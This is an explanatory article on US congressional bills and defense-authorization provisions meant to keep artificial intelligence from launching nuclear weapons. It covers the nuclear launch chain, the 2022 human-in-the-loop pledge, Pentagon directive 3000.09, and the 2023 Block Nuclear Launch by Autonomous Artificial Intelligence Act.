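# US bills and defense-authorization provisions to keep artificial intelligence from launching nuclear weapons

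## How a US nuclear launch is ordered and how Congress can restrict it

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed laws to ensure that no machine can launch a nuclear weapon by itself. Some are stand-alone bills, and others are provisions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes, but does not provide, defense spending. The Biden administration had already pledged in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review (NPR), a published statement of its nuclear policy, to keep a "human in the loop" of nuclear decisions, meaning that a system cannot complete a given action until a person acts. An NPR does not bind later administrations. The proposals would put some version of the pledge into statute.

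The bills and provisions all concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which the United States detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, from early warning satellites to the radio terminals aboard bombers. They describe the governing requirement as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and that no weapon may ever launch or detonate by accident or without such an order. A rule against machine launch serves the "never" requirement, while much of the case for artificial intelligence in NC3, such as keeping communications working under attack, concerns the "always" requirement.

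### From warning to launch

A launch can begin when the military alerts the president to an attack or when the president orders one on his own initiative. The political scientist Peter Feaver drew this distinction, and the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025) builds on it in a step-by-step account based partly on interviews with former officials. The procedures are largely secret, so the times below are outside estimates. They describe the first case, which Cold War planners designed the system to handle.

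In an attack on the United States, missile flight time limits how long the president has to decide whether to launch before the missiles land. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes policy analyses for Congress, a long-range missile from Russia could reach US territory in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine closer to shore in perhaps half that time.

Satellites detect a missile first. Their infrared sensors pick up the heat of its rocket engines about one minute after launch, according to a timeline from the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs; US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Omaha, which is responsible for the nuclear mission; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Ground radars can detect the missile in mid-flight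 about ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started. They provide an independent check because a reflection of sunlight that triggers a false detection by an infrared sensor is unlikely to trigger one by radar.

Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then judge how likely the attack is to be real and report to their commanders. Normally, more and more senior people join a conference until someone asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the officer in charge of the Pentagon command center would probably bring the president in at once. The president could be on the line minutes after the launch, before any radar has confirmed it.

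Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say the president would have less than ten minutes of the half hour to absorb the information, review his options and decide. The STRATCOM commander would probably brief him on the options, which planners prepare in advance and keep in a "black book". A military aide keeps the book close to the president at all times in a briefcase called the "football". The president can choose an option, wait, or ask STRATCOM for a new plan. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a new plan could involve only a small number of weapons, partly because lawyers and planners at STRATCOM and in the Pentagon review even plans drafted during a crisis. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear strikes, the Pentagon command center opens a formal decision conference.

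To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president, but it does not unlock the weapons. The command center then turns the president's choice into an Emergency Action Message, which could take one minute. The message is an encrypted string of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes crews need to authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. The command center sends it by several routes at once, including aircraft that trail long antennas to reach submarines under water.

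Crews compare the message with codes in their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and the missiles launch if two crews turn their keys, even if the other three refuse. These missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives. On a submarine, the launch reportedly needs four people, and the missiles would be ready after about 15 minutes. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

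People therefore act at every stage from the assessment onward. The president decides whether to launch, based on warnings that computers have already filtered, and launch officers carry out that decision.

### Who decides

The president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. He does not need the agreement of his commanders or Congress, and neither can overrule him. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) treats this power as inherent in his constitutional role as commander in chief. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but CRS expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal.

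The Federation of American Scientists argues that the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch rests largely on policy tradition. President Truman asserted it in August 1945, when he stopped further atomic bombing after Nagasaki, and the National Security Council put it in writing in 1948. Truman wanted to keep the decision away from the generals. His successors valued the rule for its speed, but they loosened it for a time. Eisenhower gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons against a major attack if they could not reach him in time. From 1957 to 1968, standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" prescribed an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Officers would have carried out those orders without anyone weighing the decision at the time, a danger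 the AI bills address in another form. President Johnson's advisers unanimously urged him to revise the orders in 1968. The last formal advance permission, held by the commander of NORAD, appears to have ended in 1992.

Separate bills, such as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025, would limit the president's own power to order a launch. Whether Congress can limit that power at all is unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. A ban on launches by machines avoids much of that difficulty because the president can still decide whether to launch.

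### Automation and machine learning

Computers have been part of this chain since the 1950s. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) traces their use from SAGE, an air defense network whose computers processed radar data and guided interceptors, through the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which filtered cluttered radar returns, to 1970s satellites that recognized missile plumes by their infrared signature. Such systems mostly follow fixed rules. Engineers decide in advance how the machine responds to a given input, such as by raising an alarm when a heat source exceeds a certain brightness, and they can in principle trace any output to a rule that someone wrote.

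In machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. No one writes down the resulting rule, and often no one can work it out by inspecting the program. The program may also fail on inputs unlike the examples, which is a problem for nuclear warning because no one has data from a real large-scale missile attack to train it on.

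Proposals for machine learning in NC3 mostly concern early warning, decision support and communications. In early warning, it could merge data from many sensors and distinguish real launches from space debris or solar reflections. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in clutter. In decision support, software could inform or recommend a choice that a person then makes, for example by simulating how an adversary would react to a given strike. In communications, it could detect jamming and reroute messages faster than operators can. The Federation of American Scientists ranks such uses by risk, with predictive maintenance and training simulators lowest and help with targeting in the middle. The highest-risk uses are strikes without human authorization and decision support in a fast crisis, where a human remains in the loop throughout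 but, under time pressure, treats the software's recommendations as authoritative.

It is hard to tell from public sources how much of this is already in service. *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, says that some components of NC3 already use AI. Major General Brandon Parker of U.S. Strategic Command said in September 2025 that modernization would add machine learning and AI "to aid operators". *On the Precipice* reports no explicit US policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points, and none of these accounts describes a US plan to let a machine order a launch.

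A ban on launch by "artificial intelligence" might not cover a trigger that follows fixed rules, which engineers could have built in the 1960s. Cortino and Murphy define "autonomous" command and control as a system that executes operations without human input. A ban that used this definition would cover both fixed-rule triggers and artificial intelligence.

### Four kinds of restriction

Congress can write a restriction in several legal forms, and two provisions that sound alike may differ greatly in force.

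A funding prohibition bars every official from committing federal money to a given activity. Congress already uses its control of money in nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) records that a recent defense law, Public Law 119-60, limited the Air Force's access to certain funds until it reported on its plan for acquiring the Airborne Command Post, a flying backup to the command centers on the ground.

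The Antideficiency Act helps give such a ban force. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law generally bars federal officers and employees from creating legal obligations to pay government funds before Congress has appropriated them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *Antideficiency Act Background* that an agency that violates the law must report the facts to the president and Congress, along with any discipline it imposed and, where appropriate, a referral to the Justice Department. GAO says its head, the Comptroller General, has received a copy of every such report since 2004.

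It is open to dispute whether spending that breaks a funding ban in an NDAA also violates the Antideficiency Act. A 2001 Justice Department opinion expressly left aside restrictions that Congress places outside appropriations acts. GAO's *Antideficiency Act* (2009) describes a later position of the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which issues legal opinions for the executive branch. The office concluded that spending against a statutory ban violates the Antideficiency Act only if the ban is part of the appropriations act that supplied the money. An NDAA is not an appropriations act, so under this interpretation a Pentagon official who defied an NDAA ban would still break the law, but the Defense Department would not have to report an Antideficiency Act violation. A sponsor who wants that act to apply therefore has reason to seek the same wording in the defense appropriations act. Restrictions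 there normally lapse with the fiscal year, while an NDAA provision can cover one year's money or that of all future years.

A direct prohibition bars a department from doing something, rather than from spending money on it. It stays in force until Congress repeals or amends it, unless the text sets an end date or lets the secretary of defense waive it. Enforcing it doesn't require proof that particular funds paid for the forbidden act, which is useful when the act is a change in procedure or a software setting that costs almost nothing. But a violation doesn't trigger the reports required by the Antideficiency Act. The department's own lawyers and inspector general enforce the prohibition, along with congressional committees, which can call witnesses and cut the next budget. Courts are unlikely to enforce either kind of ban, because a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete personal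 injury, and few people outside the government could even learn how a classified launch system works.

A statement of policy declares what US policy is, usually without a command, a penalty or a means of enforcement. Officials can cite it in internal arguments, and a committee can ask a witness why the department has departed from it. Removing it takes another act of Congress, but a president who disregards it usually violates no command. A sense of Congress is weaker still, because it only states an opinion, typically that somebody "should" do something. It has no binding force, and a later Congress can change its mind without repealing anything. Sponsors still seek such provisions because they put a majority on record and provide wording for a stronger provision later.

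### How a provision gets into the NDAA

Members who want any of these forms to become law look to the NDAA because Congress has enacted one for more than sixty fiscal years in a row. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the NDAA establishes defense policies and restrictions but doesn't give the Pentagon budget authority, which comes from separate appropriations acts. A proposal that would never get floor time as a separate bill can become law as a section of the NDAA.

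The defense authorization bill starts in the House and Senate armed services committees. In the House, subcommittees draft their portions first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021). The full committee then debates and votes on amendments to those drafts and to the chairman's mark, which covers matters outside the subcommittees' remits. The Senate committee writes its own bill. Each chamber can amend its version on the floor, although in some years the Senate never finishes that stage. A provision in one version often has no counterpart in the other.

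The House and Senate must pass a bill in identical form before it goes to the president (Congressional Research Service, 2020), so negotiators have to produce a single text. They may do this in a formal conference committee, made up mostly of members of the two armed services committees. The committee's report contains the final text and a joint explanatory statement that, according to the Congressional Research Service, "explains the various elements of the conferees' agreement". The statement is not law, but it can be the best public evidence of why a House or Senate provision was weakened or dropped.

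In practice, committee leaders often settle the text without a formal conference. For fiscal year 2025, they released their agreement on December 7, 2024, as an amendment to an unrelated bill, with an explanatory statement that had the same effect as one from a conference. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House agreed by 281 to 140 on December 11, the Senate agreed without changes by 85 to 14 on December 18, and President Biden signed the act on December 23. A member who disliked one section's wording could either accept it or vote against the whole defense bill.

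A stand-alone bill has to pass both chambers within a single two-year Congress, which ends when House members' terms expire on January 3 of each odd-numbered year. Bills in either chamber that have not become law by then lapse, even if one chamber has passed them. To try again, a sponsor must reintroduce the text under a new number and seek cosponsors and a committee hearing again. Bills from 2023 lapsed on January 3, 2025, and bills from 2026 have until January 3, 2027.

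## The human-in-the-loop pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review

The sponsors of the 2023 bill started from a promise the Biden administration had made in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The department released the unclassified review on October 27, 2022, in the same document as the National Defense Strategy and the Missile Defense Review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022).

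The pledge is the last sentence of a paragraph on unintended escalation, which the department traces to the accidental or unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. The rest of the paragraph describes other safeguards, such as layers of control over land-based missiles and redundant sensors that detect an attack, and does not mention artificial intelligence.

### What the pledge covers

"Executing" covers what happens after the president chooses an option. That means at least drafting the Emergency Action Message and turning the launch keys. A missile that fired automatically on receiving a valid message would seem to break the pledge, even if the president had ordered the launch.

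"Informing" covers the period before the decision, when sensors, warning teams and the STRATCOM commander shape what the president believes is happening. This is the more ambitious half of the pledge, because a rule that covered only the launch order would not address the danger of a president ordering a launch in response to a false warning.

The department did not define "action", so it is unclear how much of the warning process the pledge covers. Satellites and ground stations already process infrared signals automatically, without a person approving each step. If every such step were an action critical to informing the president, the United States would already have been in breach when it published the review. The department presumably meant something looser, such as requiring a person to assess a warning before it reaches the president. Software could then do a growing share of the sorting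 and interpretation as long as an officer approved the result. The department did not define "critical" either, so it can decide which actions need a person.

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review puts "in the loop" in quotation marks and doesn't define it. Common military usage contrasts it with "on the loop", where a person only watches the system and can stop it. Under that usage, the pledge would rule out a system that launched unless an officer vetoed it within a minute, but it would allow a launch if an officer approved a machine's recommendation in five seconds with no means of checking it.

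The Defense Department argued that the United States does not rely on launching its missiles while under attack, because its forces can survive a first strike, and that the president would have time for full deliberation "in the most plausible scenarios". It also kept the ability to launch under attack, and a president who used that ability would have only minutes to decide. The pledge would still require people to take part, but it sets no minimum time for them to think and does not require that they have any source of information besides the software.

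The pledge also presupposes a presidential decision that people inform and execute. It does not prevent a president from delegating the decision or making it years in advance. Even the Cold War "Furtherance" orders might have satisfied it, because officers would have performed every step.

The pledge is broader in one respect than a ban on "artificial intelligence" would be. It does not name a technology, so it applies to any kind of automation, including a trigger that follows fixed rules.

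The first Trump administration's 2018 review appears to contain no comparable promise. It called for better data analysis and displays to support presidential decisions but set no limit on automation. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, former senior director for arms control on Biden's National Security Council, said nuclear specialists asked why they should discuss AI in nuclear policy "for the first time" when they already had practical problems, such as how many more weapons the country needed and why its modernization programs were late. That may help explain why the 2022 review contains only one sentence on the subject.

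### Directive 3000.09

On January 25, 2023, three months after the review appeared, the Pentagon revised its general policy on autonomous weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) sets a looser standard than a human-in-the-loop rule. A weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to activate the weapon, and then leave the individual strikes to the machine.

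The directive replaced a November 2012 version that also used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association observed that the new text, like the old, did not clarify the phrase. The vagueness has a practical use, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles in seconds may need a different level of supervision from an armed drone. But it also makes it hard for anyone outside the department to show that a given weapon falls short. The directive is more concrete about testing, requiring the department to rigorously verify a weapon's hardware and software and test the whole system under realistic conditions.

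The directive's most important limit for nuclear launch is that it does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that classifies a missile warning, drafts a strike plan or routes an order is probably not a weapon system, so the directive would not cover most of the "informing" half of the pledge. It also fits the launch itself poorly, because a ballistic missile flies to a target that planners have chosen, and the worry about AI in NC3 is that a machine elsewhere in the chain could cause the launch.

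The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticizes it for leaving out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. This omission matters less for nuclear weapons because military crews operate them. A more immediate issue is that the wording may change. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told senators that the directive needed updating. The department's leaders can rewrite it on their own authority, as their predecessors did in 2023.

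### The 2024 framework and the statement with China

In October 2024 the Biden administration turned the pledge into an instruction on AI for the national security agencies. A White House framework, issued alongside a presidential memorandum, lists prohibited uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The wording closely follows the 2022 review, so it also leaves the meanings of "critical" and "in the loop" open. An official could more easily cite the framework against a specific project than a general statement of nuclear policy. But the framework governs only AI, so it might not cover a fixed-rule trigger that the 2022 pledge would rule out.

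On November 16, 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp had urged such a step in an earlier article. In an interview for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they called it valuable but said much work remained. Vaddi and Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, also treated it as a starting point in their conversation with ChinaTalk.

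The statement with China is narrower than the American pledge. It covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not how warnings reach a leader or how orders reach the forces. A government could let AI assemble all the information its leader acts on and still claim to honor the statement. The statement is also not a treaty, and the two presidents set up no way to verify it. Outsiders would struggle to find out what software another country runs in its command centers.

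### The pledge under the second Trump administration

The second Trump administration does not appear to have published its own NPR by early October 2026, or any other public document that rewords or withdraws the pledge. The four presidents before it each produced an NPR in their first years in office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Biden Administration's Nuclear Posture Review*.

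In October 2025 senators still seemed to expect a new Nuclear Posture Review. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll* asked Correll, then the nominee to lead STRATCOM, what role he would have in it. He said he would give military advice on the issues that affect his command. He also agreed that the president should have sole authority to authorize and terminate the use of nuclear weapons. That second answer keeps the decision with a person but does not address how much a machine may do to inform the president or carry out the order.

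In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, said that he and Correll were reexamining the guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, according to a Newsbomb article citing the *Washington Times*. The aim is to give the president more options for using tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges or lower yields, in a regional war. Colby said that this was not a broad review of nuclear strategy like the one in 2022. The details are classified. According to Mediafax's summary of an *NBC News* report, the work is part of a regular process that usually takes place under each new president, and the last update was in 2024.

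*Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), an article on the Arms Control Association's website, still described the nuclear strategy review as "forthcoming" on August 6. By September, the association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reported that officials had begun to preview the review's direction. Public discussion has been about tactical weapons, with little about automation. The 2022 pledge therefore seems to have no public replacement, and it is unclear whether the present administration considers itself committed to it. If this administration carries out only the review of the guidance, there may never be a public text to compare with the 2022 sentence.

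Strategic Command has been more forthcoming about its use of AI. Its views matter because its commander also leads the NC3 enterprise and, in that role, gives the military services their requirements and engineering standards for these systems. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), by the group's executive director, Daryl Kimball, quotes two statements by the command's leaders. In October 2024 the commander at the time said that advanced AI and data analytics "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture". In March 2026 Correll went further and called AI and machine learning "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help it analyze and interpret vast streams of data.

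Correll made similar remarks in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said that the department must use AI for "decision and warfighting advantage" and that the United States needs to coordinate autonomous systems with human control. He made the second point while discussing drones and other unmanned systems, so it is weak evidence about nuclear launch. Major General Parker's September 2025 statement that AI would "aid operators" is more relevant. None of these officers proposed letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

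Still, Kimball warns that AI attracts commanders because it processes more information faster, and that this speed may weaken human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them. Scharre and Depp, however, told War on the Rocks that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work, although some nuclear work continues, such as on the cybersecurity of NC3.

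The two accounts are compatible. Correll was describing his whole command, which does much more than send launch orders, and it can rely on AI for analysis while keeping AI away from the launch order. But the command also uses analysis to inform the president. If AI erodes the pledge, it will probably do so through analytical tools that each leave an officer formally in charge.

### How an administration can drop the pledge

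The pledge has no legal force of its own. Congress did not vote on it, and no statute requires the next administration to repeat it. A president can replace it in a new NPR, issue an order that contradicts it, or leave it out of later documents. An officer ordered to install a system that removed the human from the loop could not refuse on the ground that the NPR made the order illegal.

Administrations have reversed decisions in one another's reviews. In 2022, the Biden administration canceled a nuclear-armed cruise missile for ships and submarines and removed "hedge against an uncertain future" from the formal roles of nuclear weapons. In 2025, Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the missile was needed and, at the committee's request, committed to full funding for modernization programs that included it.

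A president could also abandon the pledge without telling the public. An NPR is the public counterpart to a set of more specific documents. The president approves guidance on the use of nuclear weapons, and the secretary of defense reviews and approves the plans that follow from it. Colby's review concerns this level of policy and, according to Newsbomb, covers the responsibilities of the STRATCOM commander, the secretary's guidance and the president's directions to the Pentagon. An administration could change the role of people in the launch process through such documents while leaving the 2022 pledge online.

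*Chapter 24* of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary of defense to brief the congressional defense committees by March 15 each year on the strategy, plans and options for using nuclear weapons. It also calls for reporting on how changes to the strategy would affect US forces and deterrence. Committee members might therefore learn that a president had loosened the rule on human involvement, but they would have no vote on the change, and secrecy rules could keep them from discussing it in public.

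The human-in-the-loop pledge in the 2022 review rested on the administration's choice, but the law required another commitment on the same page. The NDAA for fiscal year 2022 had directed the Department of Defense to commission an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning systems, so the department could not lawfully have dropped that task by changing its own policy.

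A president can withdraw the pledge alone but would need Congress to repeal a law. This difference is the sponsors' main reason for wanting a statute. Opponents can call such a law redundant as long as the executive branch keeps the pledge.

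## The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023

Six months after the Biden administration published its human-in-the-loop pledge, four members of Congress tried to make it law. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) as H.R. 2894 on April 26, 2023, with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Senate version, S. 1394, on May 1, with cosponsors Elizabeth Warren and Jeff Merkley, both Democrats, and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

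The two versions of the bill are nearly identical. Each opens with nine findings and a sense of Congress. Only the last section would be legally binding, and it consists of a one-sentence funding prohibition and two definitions.

### The findings and the sense of Congress

Findings explain why Congress is acting. They create no duties, but officials and judges may consult them when an operative clause is unclear. Several of this bill's findings rest on positions the executive branch had already taken. The sponsors quote the 2022 pledge and a political declaration on military AI that the State Department issued on February 16, 2023, which has almost the same wording about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. They also cite the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created through the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The commission recommended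 that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm" its policy that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China.

Markey's office said the bill followed through on that recommendation, which is only partly true. The bill does not address talks with Russia or China, and the recommendation did not require a statute, since a president can affirm a policy in a speech.

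Other findings cite the law of war, including the Pentagon's Law of War Manual on commanders' responsibility to reduce harm to civilians and a rule against indiscriminate attacks from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That rule is about the "placement" of weapons and comes from the convention's protocol on mines and booby traps, so it applies awkwardly to missiles. The findings also quote a 2021 report in which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued that robots lack the compassion and judgment to treat people humanely. Another finding describes the effects of a large nuclear war, including firestorms, fallout and the failure of agriculture. The last finding concludes that the United States needs human control and "human legal judgment" in nuclear command and control to comply with international humanitarian law.

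The first half of the sense of Congress repeats this legal argument, stating that the use of autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law". The sponsors avoided the older dispute over whether any use of nuclear weapons can be lawful. They claim only that a person must make the legal judgment, which includes weighing expected civilian deaths against the military advantage of a strike.

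In the second half of the bill, Congress would state its opinion that artificial intelligence should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. This nonbinding statement is the part of the bill that comes closest to its title. The bill does not define artificial intelligence or use the term in its operative section.

### The funding prohibition

The bill would prohibit spending federal money on the use of an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to "select or engage targets" for such a launch, unless the system is under "meaningful human control". Because the ban covers targeting, using a system that chose what to strike without meaningful human control would be illegal even if an officer then turned the launch key.

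The ban covers all funds that Congress authorizes "or otherwise" makes available "for any fiscal year". It would therefore apply to every federal agency, including the CIA, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Because it covers any fiscal year and has no end date, it would remain in force until Congress repealed or amended it. The bill does not let the president or the secretary of defense waive the ban. It also makes no exception for an attack that kills the national leadership, when a government might most want an automatic response.

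The section's heading refers to deploying nuclear weapons with autonomous systems, but the text prohibits only the use of such a system to launch a weapon or to choose or engage targets. The Pentagon could therefore fund research on a system that launches by itself, and arguably build and test one, without breaking the law. A violation would be certain only once the system had selected a target or fired, and by then an auditor could do little about it. In practice, the ban would have to work earlier, by giving Pentagon lawyers and budget officials a reason to reject a system that nobody could lawfully use.

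The bill contains no penalty and no requirement to report to Congress. A violation would probably not trigger a report under the Antideficiency Act either, because the bill is not an appropriations act.

### Autonomous weapons system and meaningful human control

The sponsors took their definition of "autonomous weapons system" from Directive 3000.09, which counts a system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after someone activates it. A system that an officer could watch and stop would still qualify, because it could complete the attack if the officer did nothing. A trigger that follows fixed rules could qualify as easily as a machine-learning program, because the definition doesn't depend on the technique used. But, like the directive, the definition probably excludes software that assesses missile warnings or recommends strike options.

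The sponsors tied the definition to the directive as it stands on the day the bill becomes law, so the Pentagon could not change the statute's meaning by later rewriting the directive. Because of this wording, an outdated citation in the text that Markey released is harmless. The text's first finding cites the version of the directive dated November 21, 2012, which the Pentagon had replaced in January 2023.

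The sponsors chose "meaningful human control", a stricter standard than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive. They defined it as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of "the time, location, and manner of use". Because "and" joins these elements, people must control all of them. A commander who chose the target but let a computer decide when to attack would not have meaningful human control. The Pentagon's standard has no comparable list that a lawyer could check a system against.

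A launch under current procedures would meet this definition. Planners choose the targets, the president selects an option, and the order gives crews the launch time. The missile's guidance system then works without further instructions, but it steers toward a target that people selected.

The definition is less exact about the quality of human control. "Meaningful" suggests that a token approval is not enough, but the sponsors explained the word only by listing what people must control. They set no minimum time for deliberation and did not require that the person understand the system or have independent information. They also did not specify which person must be in control, leaving other rules to determine who may give the launch order.

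The two definitions are also in tension. A weapons system is autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, but human control is meaningful only if people control that selection and engagement. One way to reconcile them is to count control exercised in advance, as when a commander specifies the target, time, place and manner of an attack and then activates a system that carries it out alone. On this interpretation, the bill would permit a system that people had programmed closely enough beforehand.

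A stricter interpretation would require human control up to the moment of the attack. No autonomous weapons system could meet that requirement, so the bill would ban all of them from nuclear launch. But the bill's wording covers only systems that are "not subject to meaningful human control". That phrase would be redundant if no autonomous system could be subject to such control, and lawyers usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. The text therefore better supports the permissive interpretation, even though the strict one seems closer to what the sponsors told the public.

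### What the sponsors argued

In a press release reprinted by the Framingham Source, a Massachusetts news site, the sponsors said the bill would codify existing policy and protect the command process against "any future change in policy". They did not claim that the Pentagon was planning to automate a launch. The argument is that one administration's promise is too weak a safeguard, whatever that administration intends.

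Lieu's main argument was that AI was developing so fast that nobody could be sure of its future role in society, and that Congress needed the foresight to protect later generations. He said the bill would keep a person in control of any use of nuclear weapons "no matter what happens in the future". He added that AI could never substitute for human judgment in that decision. Better testing might one day weaken the argument based on AI's unpredictability, but it would not affect the argument that a launch decision by its nature requires human judgment.

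Markey wanted people to keep the sole power to "command, control, and launch nuclear weapons". He said that humans must stay in the loop on any life-or-death decision to use force, "especially for our most dangerous weapons". In July 2023, just before the 78th anniversary of the first nuclear test, he called the militarization of powerful AI systems "a new kind of nuclear threat", according to Fox News (2023).

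Buck, the only Republican among the four lead sponsors, said that the military could use AI appropriately for national security. But he called it reckless and dangerous to use AI to deploy nuclear weapons "without a human chain of command and control". Of the sponsors' arguments, his allows the most use of AI elsewhere in the armed forces, and it may have been the easiest for other Republicans to accept.

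The press release has no statement from Beyer. In July 2026, when he backed a broader bill on AI weapons, he set out a view that applies to conventional as well as nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), he said that no machine should have "the power to decide to kill a human being on its own".

The bill's ban covers only launching nuclear weapons and selecting or engaging targets, but press coverage sometimes made it sound broader. Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) reported that the bill would require a human element in all protocols and systems governing nuclear devices. The same article describes a sudden rise in congressional interest in AI after the spread of tools like ChatGPT. On the day Lieu introduced the House bill, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to the heads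 of several technology companies about the security of their AI systems.

### Committee referral and expiry

H.R. 2894 eventually had 25 cosponsors, 20 Democrats and five Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics. LegiScan lists 21 Democrats because it also counts Lieu. Together, these 26 members made up about 6 percent of the House. In the Senate, ProPublica lists only the three cosponsors who joined Markey at the start, none of them Republican.

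The House referred H.R. 2894 to its Armed Services Committee and to its Foreign Affairs Committee, the latter for the parts within its remit. The Senate referred S. 1394 to its Armed Services Committee. Neither bill went any further. The legislative tracker Congress Docket lists the April 26, 2023 referral as the House bill's last action, and ProPublica lists nothing after May 1, 2023 for the Senate bill. Neither record shows a hearing or a vote.

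Party control alone does not explain this. Republicans held the House, but Markey's party held the Senate and chaired the committee that had his bill.

Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now marks the text as defunct. Lieu and Markey had not relied on the committees to advance the bills, and within three months of introducing them, both were trying to get the central idea into the NDAA for fiscal year 2024.

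### Lieu's amendments in the House

The House Armed Services Committee took up a related question first, in June 2023, when Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed that the Pentagon brief Congress on any change to Directive 3000.09. The committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc #1* (2023) lists his proposal in a package of amendments for members to consider together. The proposal would leave the policy with the Pentagon but make it harder to change without Congress knowing.

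On June 29, Lieu drafted an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023), which would have required the secretary of defense to "ensure that meaningful human control is required to launch any nuclear weapon". The print was the text of the defense bill that the House was about to debate. The amendment defined meaningful human control in almost the same way as H.R. 2894, with the same list of what people must control.

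Lieu's amendment was shorter than the bill and replaced its funding ban with a direct duty on the secretary of defense. The secretary would have had to make sure that the procedures required human control at all times, so the duty would have applied even before a launch. The amendment would have bound only the Defense Department, but that department operates the weapons. Like the bill, the amendment had no end date.

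Lieu also dropped the term "autonomous weapons system". The amendment's definition referred to "a weapon system", and its rule would have applied to any nuclear launch, whether it began with a simple timer or an advanced AI model. This removed the tension between the bill's two definitions, since nobody would have to decide whether a system was autonomous before asking whether people controlled it.

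Lieu's amendment had more visible bipartisan backing than Markey's Senate bill. Fox News reported on July 5 that the amendment's supporters included two Republicans, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona and Zachary Nunn of Iowa, and four Democrats, Chrissy Houlahan, Seth Moulton, Rashida Tlaib and Beyer. Fox also reported that senior military leaders said they already kept humans in charge, based on an interview with AI advisers at Central Command about tactical decisions. Central Command runs operations in the Middle East and does not control the nuclear forces, so the advisers' remarks are weak evidence about nuclear launch.

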